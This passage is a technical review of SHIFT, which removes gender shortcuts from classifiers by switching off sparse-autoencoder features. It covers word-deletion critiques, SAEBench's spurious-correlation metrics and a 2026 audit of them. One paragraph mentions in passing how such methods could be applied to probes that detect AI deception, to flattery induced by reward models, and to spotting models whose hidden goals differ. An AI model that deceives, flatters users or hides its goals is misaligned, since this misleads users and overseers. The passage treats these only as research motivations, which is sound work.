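| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 92.4% | 93.6% | 91.9% |

The original classifier mostly learned gender. It gets almost every typical biography right and about three quarters of the atypical ones wrong. The average TPR gap, counted as positive when it favours the more typical gender, is 75 percentage points. SHIFT reduces it to 8 points and retraining to 4.

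After retraining, SHIFT matches the overall accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data, but its worst-group accuracy is about 3 points lower. The retrained probe did not relearn the gender shortcut, so the edit had removed most of the gender information that a linear probe could easily learn to use.

Concept bottleneck probing is an alternative method that also needs no labelled male nurses. The experiment used 20 keywords related to the intended task, such as "hospital", "triage", "tenure" and "dissertation". Each biography's representation was replaced with 20 numbers measuring its similarity to the keywords, and a probe was trained on those numbers alone. This removes much of the shortcut but not all of it, perhaps because the model's representation of a word like "nurse" itself carries some gender information.

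For the two rows labelled "best", the 55 neurons or features that contribute most to gender predictions were chosen using the balanced set's labels. These rows are reference points, since SHIFT has no access to those labels. Choosing features by human judgement worked as well overall as choosing them automatically with the labels. Switching off neurons worked much worse, because the neurons most involved in recognising gender were also useful for recognising occupations.

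One figure in the table must be wrong or come from a different test sample. If the classifier with the best 55 features switched off scored 62.9% in its worst group, accuracy in another group would have to exceed 100% to match the other figures. This low score is therefore weak evidence that human judgement beat the automatic selection.

### Larger models and specialised autoencoders

In 2025 the researchers added results for Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, and a control experiment on Pythia-70M. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen features in the control left accuracy almost unchanged at 61.8%, so the choice of features matters, not just the number.

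On Gemma-2-2B, 43 of 46 influential features were judged irrelevant. Switching these off raised accuracy only from 67.7% to 76.0%, and worst-group accuracy from 18.2% to 50.0%. Concept bottleneck probing did much better at this stage, with 90.2% and 86.7%. After retraining, SHIFT reached 95.0% and 92.9%, almost the same as training on balanced data. Most of the improvement here came after retraining, because switching off the features had also disrupted the original probe's ability to recognise occupations.

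SHIFT can remove a signal cleanly only if the autoencoder has separate features for it. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, tried to improve the available features by specialising the autoencoders for biographies. They used five biographies as search queries to retrieve 8 million tokens of related text from a general corpus, then trained the existing Pythia-70M autoencoders further on that text:

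| Autoencoders | Occupation, SHIFT | Worst group, SHIFT | Occupation, with retraining | Worst group, with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 88.5% | 76.0% | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Specialised | 90.2% | 88.5% | 93.4% | 89.5% |
| General, cut to one eighth of the features | 80.5% | 48.6% | 80.0% | 57.1% |
| Specialised, cut to one eighth of the features | 89.6% | 78.8% | 93.2% | 88.5% |

The gain in worst-group accuracy was 12.5 points before retraining and only half a point after. The larger gain is also uncertain. Muhamed and colleagues report a gender accuracy of 53.4% for the specialised version, which puts its average accuracy on atypical biographies at 86.8%. If all the figures come from the same balanced set, its worst-group accuracy cannot be higher than that average.

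A bigger problem is how they chose the features. They ranked the features using gender labels on the balanced set rather than a person's judgement, tried switching off between 1 and 200 of them, and kept the number that gave the best occupation accuracy on development data. Yet their figures for the general autoencoders are identical to those that Marks and colleagues obtained with human judgement, so some of the improvement may come from the selection procedure rather than from better features. The experiment also used the kind of labelled data that SHIFT was designed to do without.

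The versions with fewer features are clearer evidence of how SHIFT can fail. With only an eighth of the general features available, retraining did not improve overall accuracy, and the probe's predictions still matched gender on 68.8% of biographies. If no feature captures part of the gender signal, SHIFT can't switch that part off, and the retrained probe can learn to use it again.

CircuitLasso, a method that Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, makes the search for influential features cheaper. It takes the sparse autoencoder features from a single layer, averages them over the tokens and trains a linear classifier directly on them. A penalty on the size of the weights pushes most weights to zero or close to it:

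$$\min_{A}\; L(y, A^{\top} z) + \lambda \lVert A \rVert_1$$

Here z is the list of averaged features, A holds their weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A person inspects the features with the largest weights and sets the gender-related ones to zero. The search needs no gradients from the language model. On Gemma-2-9B, the largest model tested, it took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for SHIFT. These times exclude the human inspection, which would probably take much longer. CircuitLasso reduces that work by a smaller proportion, from 71 selected features to 59.

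Yin and colleagues report these results for Gemma-2-9B:

| Method | Occupation | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.8% | 23.4% |
| SHIFT | 77.1% | 67.9% |
| CircuitLasso | 81.5% | 69.8% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 94.7% | 91.5% |
| Probe on a few autoencoder features | 95.0% | 91.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 96.0% | 90.3% |
| CircuitLasso with retraining | 96.9% | 91.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 95.7% | 90.5% |

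Even with this larger model, the original classifier fails on most members of its worst group. But five of the eight classifiers, including the one that had access to balanced data, are within about 2 points of each other on both measures. With so little room for improvement, the task is hardly useful for distinguishing between good methods. Concept bottleneck probing, with its 20 keywords, also matches the best worst-group result without a sparse autoencoder. The comparison leaves out an even simpler method, deleting the gendered words.

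### Deleting the words instead

By 2025, critics of the test had argued that separating nurses from professors is too easy a task to validate SHIFT, because features that respond to particular words would be enough to solve it. They ran most of their experiments on Pythia-70M.

They first split the 55 features that Marks and colleagues had switched off into two groups. Ten belonged to the autoencoder for the word embeddings, which represent each token before the model has taken any context into account. The other 45 came from later parts of the model. Without retraining the probe, the results were:

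| Features switched off | Occupation | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| All 55 | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| Only the 10 at the embeddings | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Only the other 45 | 84% | 58.5% |

Most of the improvement comes from the ten embedding features alone. This makes sense because everything later in the model is computed from the embeddings. If the embedding of "she" no longer shows that the word is female, later layers have less gender information to pass on.

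The critics then left the model unedited and instead deleted pronouns, possessive pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies. They trained an ordinary probe on the ambiguous set. With activations from layer 1, the probe reached 93.7% accuracy and 89.2% worst-group accuracy. SHIFT with retraining had reached 93.1% and 89.0%.

The match depends on the layer. When the critics used layer 4, as in the original test, word deletion gave 86.5% accuracy, much better than the original 61.9% but 6.6 points below SHIFT with retraining. The layer 1 result shows that SHIFT isn't necessary for high accuracy on this task, but SHIFT might also do better at layer 1, so the result doesn't show that deletion is as good when both use the same probe.

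Finally, they trained a probe on the word embeddings of a different model, because Pythia's embeddings worked less well. After word deletion, the probe reached 92.7% on the balanced set, compared with 89% for a probe trained on balanced data with the gendered words left in. The critics note that this ranking came from one random seed. Confounded data should be no better than balanced data for learning the task, so the reversal suggests that differences of a few points on this benchmark can come from chance or details of training.

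The critics concluded that this dataset is a bad test of SHIFT, not that SHIFT is a bad method. They called for tasks where the relevant property depends on more than individual words, and where SHIFT would have to beat word deletion and ordinary probes by enough to justify the effort of training sparse autoencoders. They suggested improving a probe that detects deception, or removing irrelevant features from a reward model, which scores answers during training, and checking whether the resulting language model flatters users less. They also proposed using SHIFT to tell apart models that behave identically in training but have different goals.

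Their broader complaint was about the choice of concepts. Gender and occupation are easier to separate than "what the person wants" and "what looks good to the person", the pair that motivated the original test. A method could do very well on the first pair without making any progress on the second.

### Why averaging makes word cues sufficient

The probes in these experiments average the representations of all the tokens in a biography. At the embedding level, this turns a linear probe into a bag-of-words classifier. If e(w<sub>t</sub>) is the embedding of token t and u holds the probe's weights, the score for a text of n tokens is

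$$u \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} e(w_t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} u \cdot e(w_t)$$

plus a constant. Each word contributes a fixed amount, u·e(w), wherever it appears and whatever surrounds it.

In an invented example, a female professor's biography has ten academic words that each add 2 points towards "professor", and five uses of "she" or "her" that each add 6 points towards "nurse". The probe therefore wrongly predicts "nurse", by 30 points to 20. Deleting the pronouns corrects the prediction, because it removes the 30 points for "nurse" and leaves the 20 for "professor" unchanged. The other words keep their points because their embeddings do not depend on context.

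In later layers, a token's representation also depends on the tokens before it. After "she", the representation of "graduated" may encode that the subject is a woman. Switching off features at that stage means removing this information from many tokens, whereas deleting "she" from the text prevents the model from copying it to them. Averaging still helps the probe in later layers, because a cue anywhere in the biography contributes to the average and the probe doesn't have to find the right token.

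Word deletion probably works so well here because nurses and professors also have very different working vocabularies. Once the pronouns are gone, words such as "patients" and "research" are more common than the remaining traces of gender and predict the occupation more reliably. In the full dataset, which includes pairs as similar as surgeons and physicians, scrubbing left about three quarters of the TPR gap. That deletion works on two occupations is therefore not evidence that it would remove most of the bias across all 28.

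### What the reply accepted

A commenter on the critique agreed that simpler methods can match SHIFT on this task, but distinguished between whether a method works as intended and whether it is better than simple alternatives. SHIFT could have failed the first test by leaving enough gender information for the retrained probe to pick up the shortcut again, but it did not. The word-deletion result counts against SHIFT on the second question, which the commenter thought people tend to underrate.

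One possible defence of SHIFT is that word deletion will fail on harder tasks, while there is no reason to expect SHIFT to. The commenter found this shaky. SHIFT may have worked here only because switching off features for "she" and "her" is essentially a complicated way of deleting those words. If so, it could fail wherever deletion does.

The commenter saw the results that do not depend on embedding features as "very weak evidence" that SHIFT works more generally. On Pythia-70M, the 45 later features raised accuracy from 61.9% to 84%, though worst-group accuracy reached only 58.5%. The test on Gemma-2-2B used no embedding autoencoder, so its 95.0% accuracy after retraining came entirely from features in later parts of the model. But a feature in a later layer can still respond mainly to a single word, so neither result shows that SHIFT can remove a confound that words alone don't reveal.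 The commenter thought only tests on other tasks, with word deletion as a baseline, could settle the question.

According to the reply, SHIFT also has an advantage over deleting gendered words, which requires someone to know already that gender is the confound. With SHIFT, a person who inspects the influential features may notice a confound that nobody had named.

### What each method needs to know

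The methods differ in what they add to the training labels:

| Method | What it adds | Must someone know the confound beforehand? | Uses labelled male nurses or female professors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word deletion | A list of gendered words | Yes | No |
| Concept bottleneck probing | Keywords for the two occupations | No | No |
| SHIFT and CircuitLasso | Sparse autoencoders and a person's judgement of each influential feature | Not in principle | No |
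| SHIFT with specialised autoencoders, as tested | Five biographies for retrieval, and gender labels to select features | Yes | Yes |
| Training on balanced data | Occupation labels in all four cells | Yes, to balance the cells | Yes |

The entry for SHIFT says "in principle" because the published test did not check it. Marks and colleagues built the confound themselves, so they knew what to look for when they judged the features. A feature for "husband" is easy to dismiss when you already suspect gender. In a better test, researchers would plant a confound without telling the people who inspect the features, and count how often the inspectors find it. They would also include data with no planted confound, to see how often the inspectors remove something useful.

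The general text that people read to interpret SHIFT's features probably includes passages about female professors and male nurses, so a commenter suggested that SHIFT belongs with methods that have access to unlabelled disambiguating examples. One of the researchers behind the experiments replied that the ambiguous biographies alone would have been almost as useful, since some features are active only on female pronouns. Those biographies could not rule out a feature that responds to female pronouns only when they refer to nurses, but the researcher considered that far-fetched. The researcher conceded that such alternatives could be harder to dismiss with larger models and subtler behaviour.

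If the aim is to remove a known confound, word deletion is the natural baseline. A fair comparison would use the same layers and tuning, and several random seeds, for both methods. It would also have to choose the layer without looking at the balanced set, because selecting for balanced accuracy uses labels that are supposed to be unavailable.

Deleting words from a prepared list requires knowing the confound in advance. Concept bottleneck probing relies on knowledge of the occupations instead, so it can be used when the confound is unknown, and it did well on both Gemma models. However, it does not identify the confound.

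A simpler way to find the confound would be to apply the steps of SHIFT to words. A researcher could train a bag-of-words classifier on the ambiguous biographies, list the words with the largest weights, delete those they judge irrelevant to the job, and retrain. "She" and "he" would very likely be near the top of the list, so the researcher would not need to suspect gender beforehand. To improve on this method, sparse autoencoders would need to reveal confounds that the list misses, such as one that depends on how words are combined.

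## Using the biographies task to score sparse autoencoders

Because SHIFT depends on how well the sparse autoencoder separates gender from occupation, researchers have also used SHIFT to compare autoencoders. They keep the debiasing procedure fixed, swap in different autoencoders, and treat the debiased classifier's accuracy as a measure of autoencoder quality.

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so developers can't check an autoencoder's features against a correct answer. They usually compare designs by how accurately the autoencoder reconstructs activations and how few features it needs. An autoencoder can score well on both measures and still mix gender and occupation in one feature.

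Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) turned SHIFT into an automatic test in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) calls this test spurious correlation removal, includes it as one of eight measures in a public test suite, and reports results for over 200 autoencoders of seven designs.

### Spurious correlation removal

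For professors and nurses, the test works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to predict occupation from male professors and female nurses only. SAEBench uses 4,000 training texts of up to 128 tokens.
2. Train another probe to predict gender, and use it to rank the autoencoder's features.
3. Set the top N features to zero. The part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct stays as it was.
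4. Without retraining the biased probe, measure its occupation accuracy on balanced texts.

The ranking replaces the person who judges features in SHIFT. A feature's rank depends on the size of

$$(d \cdot P)\,(\bar a_{1} - \bar a_{2})$$

where d is the feature's direction, P holds the gender probe's weights, and the two averages are the feature's mean activation for each gender. A feature ranks high if the gender probe relies on its direction and it is more active for one gender than the other. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues also tried having a language model discard features that looked unrelated to the unwanted attribute. Scores with and without this filter correlated at 0.81, and SAEBench leaves it out.

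The score is the share of the possible improvement that the removal achieves:

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{baseline}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{baseline}}}$$

The baseline is the biased probe's accuracy before removal, and the oracle is a probe trained without the confound. The figures Marks and colleagues reported for SHIFT on Pythia-70M would give a score of (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86. Switching off 55 neurons instead of 55 features would give 0.44. A score of 0 means the removal did not change the probe's accuracy, and a negative score means it lowered it.

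SAEBench averages over eight pairs from two datasets:

| Dataset | Attribute to remove | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Bias in Bios | Gender | Professor and nurse; architect and journalist; surgeon and psychologist; attorney and teacher |
| Amazon reviews | Sentiment | Books and CDs; software and electronics; pet supplies and office products; industrial products and toys |

In the Amazon variant, the probe has to recognise the product category. Its training set might contain only positive reviews of books and negative reviews of CDs, so sentiment predicts the category perfectly.

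### Targeted probe perturbation

Spurious correlation removal needs texts with two labels each, while its companion test, targeted probe perturbation, needs only one label with several classes. For the latter, SAEBench uses five occupations (accountant, architect, attorney, dentist and filmmaker) and five product categories.

The researchers train one probe per class to tell that class from the others. They then remove the N features that contribute most to one probe and measure how much accuracy every probe loses. The score is the average loss for the targeted probe minus the average loss for the others. If removing the "dentist" features lowered the dentist probe's accuracy by 20 percentage points and that of the other four probes by 2 points each, the dentist class would contribute a difference of 0.18. A high score requires features that matter a lot to one occupation and little to the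 rest.

### The original validation

In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the scores tracked the quality of sparse autoencoders. On Gemma-2-2B, two newer designs, TopK and JumpReLU, scored higher on spurious correlation removal than the standard one. On average, scores also rose during training and reached 85% of their final value after 20 million of 200 million tokens. The comparison of designs is fairly weak evidence because it assumes that the newer designs are better.

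One problem with targeted probe perturbation is that a standard autoencoder with random weights did relatively well on it without the language-model filter. The researchers attribute this to the autoencoder having about 9,000 features active at once, far more than a trained one.

An appendix gives results for professors and nurses on Pythia-70M, using the same setting as SHIFT:

| Where features were removed | Occupation accuracy |
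|---|---|
| Nowhere | 59% |
| Word embeddings and layers 0 to 4 | 88% |
| Word embeddings only | 86% |
| Layers 0 to 4 only | 84% |
| Layer 4 only, with one TopK autoencoder | 90% |

The paper uses this table to show that one good autoencoder can replace the sixteen that SHIFT needed in layers 0 to 4. But the table also shows that the word embeddings alone account for almost all of the improvement, which matches the word-deletion critique. For this pair, an autoencoder can score well by isolating words such as "she", whether or not it separates more abstract concepts.

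Another appendix shows that the task changes with the language model. On balanced texts, the biased probe's accuracies for gender and occupation can add up to at most 150%, so the more it relies on one, the less it can rely on the other. The probe was 77% accurate on gender and 72% on occupation with Pythia-70M, but 64% and 86% with Gemma-2-2B, which left little gender bias to remove. The researchers therefore reversed the task for Gemma, removing occupation features to improve gender classification. The best result raised gender accuracy to 83% and lowered occupation accuracy to 65%. A good score on the reversed task shows that an autoencoder can isolate occupation, but not that it can help remove gender bias.

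### Ranking designs by the score

SAEBench reports its main results at N = 20 features, few enough for a person to inspect. At typical sparsity on Gemma-2-2B, the best design was Matryoshka, which trains nested sets of features so that the smaller sets have to capture broad concepts. It reconstructed activations slightly worse than some other designs, so it would have ranked lower on the usual measures. Its advantage in spurious correlation removal did not appear on the smaller model Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that small models represent concepts such as professions less robustly.

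Other researchers have used the score to argue for their own designs. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, combined eight autoencoders, each trained on what the previous ones had failed to reconstruct. They compared this method, called boosting, with one larger autoencoder that had the same total number of features, again at N = 20:

| Pair | One large autoencoder | Boosting |
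|---|---|---|
| Professor and nurse | 0.047 | 0.066 |
| Architect and journalist | 0.006 | 0.013 |
| Surgeon and psychologist | 0.037 | 0.045 |
| Attorney and teacher | 0.021 | 0.029 |

Boosting scores better in all four pairs, but the 95% confidence intervals from five runs overlap in each. Even the best score closes less than 7% of the gap to the oracle, so both methods leave the bias almost intact.

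Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) let features take negative values in *AbsTopK*, so one feature can stand for "man" when positive and "woman" when negative. They report marked gains in spurious correlation removal. Some of the gain may come from how the test counts features, because a conventional autoencoder needs at least two features for the same contrast and uses up two of its N removals on them.

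### The 2026 audit

In May 2026, Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested the tests. Chanin is also one of the researchers behind SAEBench.

To measure noise, Chanin scored the same Gemma-2-2B autoencoder five times with different random seeds. Chanin used the spread to calculate how far apart two autoencoders' scores must be, with one run each, for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level. This threshold is about 3.9 times the standard deviation, which allows for noise in both scores and for estimating the standard deviation from only five runs.

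Chanin trained four autoencoders, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at 28 points during training to see whether their scores improved.

The last experiment used synthetic activations, built by adding up known features from a set of 16,384. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on them and measured each one's true quality by how closely its learned directions matched the known ones. Each spurious correlation task paired a known target feature, or a combination of two, with a known unwanted feature.

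The table combines the results for spurious correlation removal. The thresholds for N = 50 and N = 100 are calculated from the published standard deviations.

| N | Average score | Smallest reliable difference | Autoencoders whose score fell during training | Rank correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.174 | 0.031 | 2 of 4 | +0.65 |
| 50 | 0.349 | 0.063 | 4 of 4 | −0.31 |
| 100 | 0.364 | 0.063 | 4 of 4 | −0.15 |
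| 500 | 0.351 | 0.086 | 4 of 4 | −0.64 |

At N = 500, better autoencoders tend to get lower scores. At N = 10, the correlation is positive, but a perfect autoencoder, which Chanin built from the known features, scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

Targeted probe perturbation did worse. At N = 10, its average score was 0.025 with a standard deviation of 0.010, so the smallest reliable difference is larger than the score. Its correlation with true quality was about zero. Scores rose during training at N = 10 but fell for all four autoencoders at N = 50 and above.

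The falling scores do not necessarily contradict the 2024 validation, because the two experiments cover different stages of training. Most of the rise in 2024 came within the first 20 million tokens, whereas Chanin's trends leave out the first 100 million. Spurious correlation removal may distinguish a barely trained autoencoder from a trained one but fail to track later improvement. Chanin's analysis excludes the untrained starting point, so it does not support his claim that the decline implies an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. In a separate control at N = 10, an autoencoder with random weights scored −0.002, compared with 0.208 for the trained one.

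The score has more trouble distinguishing small design changes. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design from three random starting points each. At N = 10, a different variant scored highest for each starting point, and the choice of variant explained only 9% of the variation in scores, which is no more than chance could produce. The score did better on the four autoencoders that differed a lot. For N up to 20, the differences between them were more than three times as large as the fluctuations between snapshots. SAEBench's result for Matryoshka, a large difference at N = 20, is therefore more reliable than a lead of 0.01 between similar designs.

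### Why better autoencoders can score lower

Chanin documents the reversal without proposing a cause. Two features of the procedure could produce it.

One possible explanation is the fixed number of removals. In the synthetic tasks, the unwanted attribute consists of one or two known features. A perfect autoencoder has one feature for each, so at N = 500, or 12% of each autoencoder's 4,096 features, nearly all the removals affect something else, possibly the target. A worse autoencoder may spread the attribute over many features, so more of the removals are useful. Some results on real text fit this explanation. For a Gemma autoencoder with about 16,000 features, the score peaked at 0.410 for N = 50 and fell to 0.302 for N = 500. For a Llama-3.1-8B autoencoder, however, the score was still rising at N = 500.

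The other is that the biased probe keeps its old decision threshold. Suppose it adds 0.9 points if the target is present and 1.1 if the unwanted attribute is present, and answers "yes" above 1 point. It is right on all its training examples, where the two always occur together or not at all. On balanced data, the result depends on how much of the attribute the autoencoder removes:

| Attribute removed | Both present | Only target | Only attribute | Neither | Accuracy |
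|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0, right | 0.9, wrong | 1.1, wrong | 0, right | 50% |
| Half | 1.45, right | 0.9, wrong | 0.55, right | 0, right | 75% |
| All | 0.9, wrong | 0.9, wrong | 0, right | 0, right | 50% |

If the oracle is 100% accurate, removing half the attribute scores 0.5 and removing all of it scores 0. The target still separates the examples perfectly after complete removal, but the threshold is now too high. This could explain why the perfect autoencoder ranked below many imperfect ones.

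This problem may affect the biographies less, because features for "he" and "she" push the probe in opposite directions, so removing both does not necessarily shift the average. If the top N features are mostly for one gender, removing them still shifts it. Retraining the probe, which gave SHIFT most of its improvement on Gemma-2-2B, would reset the threshold. Repeating the synthetic experiment with an adjusted threshold would show how much of the reversal this problem explains.

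### Faults of the data and faults of the procedure

The synthetic experiment contains no biographies or reviews, so its reversal cannot come from SAEBench's choice of datasets, and adding more occupations would not fix it. The procedure is also sensitive to details of probe training. In one run of the synthetic experiment, raising the number of examples per training step from 16 to 64 lowered the correlation with true quality from 0.79 to 0.54. Karvonen and colleagues found that with a large batch size on Gemma-2-2B, the biased probe hardly learned gender, so the test had almost nothing to remove.

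Dividing by the gap between oracle and baseline makes the score noisier when the gap is small. An error of one percentage point in the accuracy after removal changes the score by 0.03 if the gap is 30 points, but by 0.1 if the gap is 10 points. Scores are therefore least stable for pairs in which the biased probe already does well.

The datasets would limit even a perfect procedure, because their eight pairs and two unwanted attributes involve only a tiny part of an autoencoder's features. For professors and nurses, isolating a few words is nearly enough to do well on the task. An autoencoder that handles gender well could still handle most other concepts badly.

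More datasets would probably reduce the noise too, though the evidence is indirect. The most reliable metric in Chanin's audit measures how well a few features identify a concept across 113 datasets, and it can detect accuracy differences of 0.004 to 0.008. Its probes are also tuned more carefully, so the number of datasets may not be the main reason it can detect such small differences. An older version with five datasets can detect differences of 0.012 when it uses five features.

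Chanin recommends that researchers stop using spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. The other SAEBench developers appear not to have published a reply or a revised version of either test. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (August 2026) still includes the score among its measures of autoencoder quality, but describes the baseline as accuracy on the biased data. In SAEBench, the baseline is accuracy on balanced data, where the shortcut fails. With the paper's example values of 95% for the baseline and 75% for the best achievable accuracy, the score's denominator would be negative, and an autoencoder that raised accuracy would get a negative score.

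## Whether benchmark results carry over to other tasks and to current language models

The ranking of debiasing methods can change with the imbalance even within one dataset, so a ranking from one dataset may well not hold on another. Bell and colleagues compared published results for 22 methods, scored by worst-group accuracy, across several benchmarks. The best method on Waterbirds, where the background of a photograph usually matches the kind of bird, was the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark. Scores on the two were negatively correlated. On both benchmarks, scores varied enough to distinguish the methods, with a standard deviation of about 6 points. When Bell and colleagues ran the methods themselves, a different one came first on Waterbirds.

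### The statistic K

Bell and colleagues set three requirements for a valid benchmark. Ordinary training must produce a clear difference between groups, and different methods must get different scores. The benchmark must also have convergent validity, meaning it ranks methods in much the same order as other benchmarks with a similar problem.

Checking convergent validity requires a measure of how similar two benchmarks are. The correlation between label and attribute is not enough, because a model that sees only grey images cannot exploit a link between the label and a colour, however strong the link is. The difficulty a confound creates also depends on how easily the model learns the attribute and how easily it learns the label. Bell and colleagues combine all of this in one statistic, K:

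1. Train a model in the ordinary way.
2. Train the same model again, weighting each example by the inverse of its cell's size, so that the shortcut no longer pays.
3. Take the test examples from the worst group and compare how probable the two models make their correct labels.

$$K = \log \frac{P(Y^{\mathrm{WG}} \mid X^{\mathrm{WG}}, M_{\mathrm{RW}})}{P(Y^{\mathrm{WG}} \mid X^{\mathrm{WG}}, M_{\mathrm{ERM}})}$$

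X and Y are the inputs and labels of the worst group (WG), M<sub>RW</sub> is the reweighted model, and M<sub>ERM</sub> is the ordinary one. If the ordinary model gives a correct label a probability of 0.22 and the reweighted model gives it 0.6, the natural log of 0.6/0.22 is about 1. A high K means the shortcut was a major reason the worst group was hard. If K is near zero, the group is hard for some other reason or isn't hard.

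K behaved as intended in most of their checks. It rose when they strengthened the correlation in two image datasets and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds in Waterbirds. It became less reliable when they corrupted the attribute labels.

They tested two text datasets, using BERT as the model:

| | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Is an online comment toxic? | Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? |
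| Attribute | Mention of a demographic group | Negation words |
| K | 1.00 | −0.15 |
| Spread of accuracy between groups, ordinary training | 19.4 points | 10.8 points |
| Spread of worst-group accuracy between methods | 8.1 points | 10.9 points |
| Convergent validity | 0.30 | −0.04 |

Ordinary training leaves large differences between groups on both CivilComments and MultiNLI, but the confound seems to be the main cause only on CivilComments. On MultiNLI, reweighting made the correct labels in the worst group slightly less probable. Bell and colleagues do not consider this a flaw in MultiNLI, because its creators built it for a different purpose.

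The convergent validity scores for text are weaker evidence than the K values. With only two text datasets, the scores must rest largely on comparisons with image benchmarks. But K depends on the model, and Bell and colleagues acknowledge that K values from BERT are not comparable with those from the image model they used elsewhere.

They suggest that practitioners calculate K for their own data and use the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest K. On five of the eight image datasets tested, this did at least as well as choosing by average performance, but most of the gains were under half a point. On one dataset, it did almost 8 points worse than averaging over the valid benchmarks. Simple resampling and reweighting were among the most consistent methods, as they were on the skewed tweets.

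### Applying K to the tweets and the biographies

Bell and colleagues did not test the biographies or the dialect tweets. The tweets would be easier to test. A researcher could fine-tune BERT twice on the 100,000 skewed tweets, once with equal weights and once with inverse cell weights, and compare the two models on the worst of the four test cells. Repeating this at several levels of skew would show whether K rises as the confound gets stronger. The result would not apply to the older DeepMoji classifiers, for which K would have to be measured separately. Errors in the automatic dialect labels could also distort the result.

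On the biographies, the worst of the 56 cells might be female rappers, with only about 34 test texts, so K would be noisy. Weighting by cell size would also help rappers of both genders because rappers are rare, so K could be high even without a gender confound. Balancing gender only within each occupation would avoid this problem. For the version with only male professors and female nurses, K is undefined because two cells are empty and have no weights.

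Testing convergent validity would require running the same methods with the same base model on several more text benchmarks. Published results already give a rough idea of whether the other two requirements are met. On the skewed tweets, ordinary training leaves a large gap, as it should, but most of the debiasing methods produce such similar results that the benchmark hardly distinguishes between them.

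### Bias before and after fine-tuning

These benchmarks score classifiers fine-tuned on labelled examples. People often use current language models without such fine-tuning, so it matters whether a classifier's bias comes from the pretrained model or from the fine-tuning data.

Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, studied this with BERT on scrubbed biographies and on Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. They measured the pretrained bias for an occupation by how strongly BERT associates it with "she" rather than "he" in sentences such as "she is a nurse". They then fitted

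$$\log \frac{\mathrm{TPR}_{\text{she}}}{\mathrm{TPR}_{\text{he}}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \times \text{pretrained bias} + \beta_2 \times \text{share of women in the fine-tuning data}$$

The share of women in an occupation's biographies had the larger coefficient, and adding noise to BERT's word embeddings before fine-tuning barely changed the final bias. But the two predictors overlap. Occupations with many women in the biographies probably also appear more often with "she" in BERT's pretraining text, so a regression cannot cleanly separate their effects.

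When Baksi and colleagues retrained the whole model, undersampling the more common gender in each occupation did not reduce the bias, but deleting the 75 words closest to "he" and "she" in BERT's representations reduced it in every occupation. Balancing did reduce the gap in Han and colleagues' experiments, which kept BERT fixed. Which remedy works may therefore depend on how much of the model is trainable.

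The toxicity results fit the paper's title less well. Removing all mentions of a term such as "gay" from the fine-tuning comments reduced the bias only when BERT had no pretraining. Even after this removal, the pretrained classifier labelled the word "gay" by itself as toxic. Cleaning the fine-tuning data therefore did not remove an association that the model already had. The method also can't be used on a model that is prompted rather than fine-tuned.

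*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* trains a text generator, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on the real biographies and then, over five rounds, on biographies the model wrote itself from the first 30 tokens of real ones. To measure bias, the researchers asked the model to choose between the correct occupation and a similar one, such as nurse and physician. The gap score rose from 13.2 after training on real text to 19.4 after the fifth round. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, improved from 16.1 to 10.6, but the researchers measured it on each round's own training text, and machine-written text may be easier to predict.

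Other measures of bias in the same model gave conflicting results. The model preferred the stereotyped version in 55.6% of test sentences, down from 57.8%, while a broader bias score doubled. In another version, where the model wrote new biographies after seeing three examples, the gap score rose to 18.8 and then fell to 13.5 as accuracy declined. A TPR gap on the biographies is therefore a poor substitute for other measures of a model's bias, even when the model has trained on those biographies.

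Tests designed for text generators can also have confounds. *Causally Testing Gender Bias in LLMs* (Chen, C R et al., 2025) points out that people who write such tests often choose a stereotype and the sentence around it together, so a model's answer may reflect the sentence rather than the stereotype. The paper avoids this by combining each of 40 jobs with each of 50 prompt templates.

When asked directly about a worker's gender, ten open models gave male answers for male-dominated jobs 84% to 100% of the time and female answers for female-dominated jobs 54% to 86% of the time. The actual workforces in these jobs are 94% male and 89% female, respectively. Chen and colleagues deliberately do not define the ideal answer. The test also differs from the biographies task, in which a model predicts a job from a text, so a model that always refers to an unknown nurse as "she" could still recognise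 every male nurse from his biography.

### Removing a stereotype but keeping the knowledge

Some tasks require knowledge about groups, so a debiasing method should not remove it everywhere. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) tested whether the language model Gemma-2-9B could lose its stereotypes about occupations and still recognise which names are typical of which group. They switched off 100 sparse autoencoder features per layer, chosen either for their effect on the model's answer or for their correlation with a group.

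They measured bias as the distance between the model's answers and a reference distribution, using Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, R) = \sum_{c} P(c) \log \frac{P(c)}{R(c)}$$

P(c) is the share of the model's answers that fall in category c. For gender and race, the reference R is an equal share for each group. For the education level an occupation requires, R is the distribution in US labour statistics.

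| Bias about occupations | Features switched off | Change in bias | Change in name recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Those with most effect on gender answers for names | −6.1% | +0.8% |
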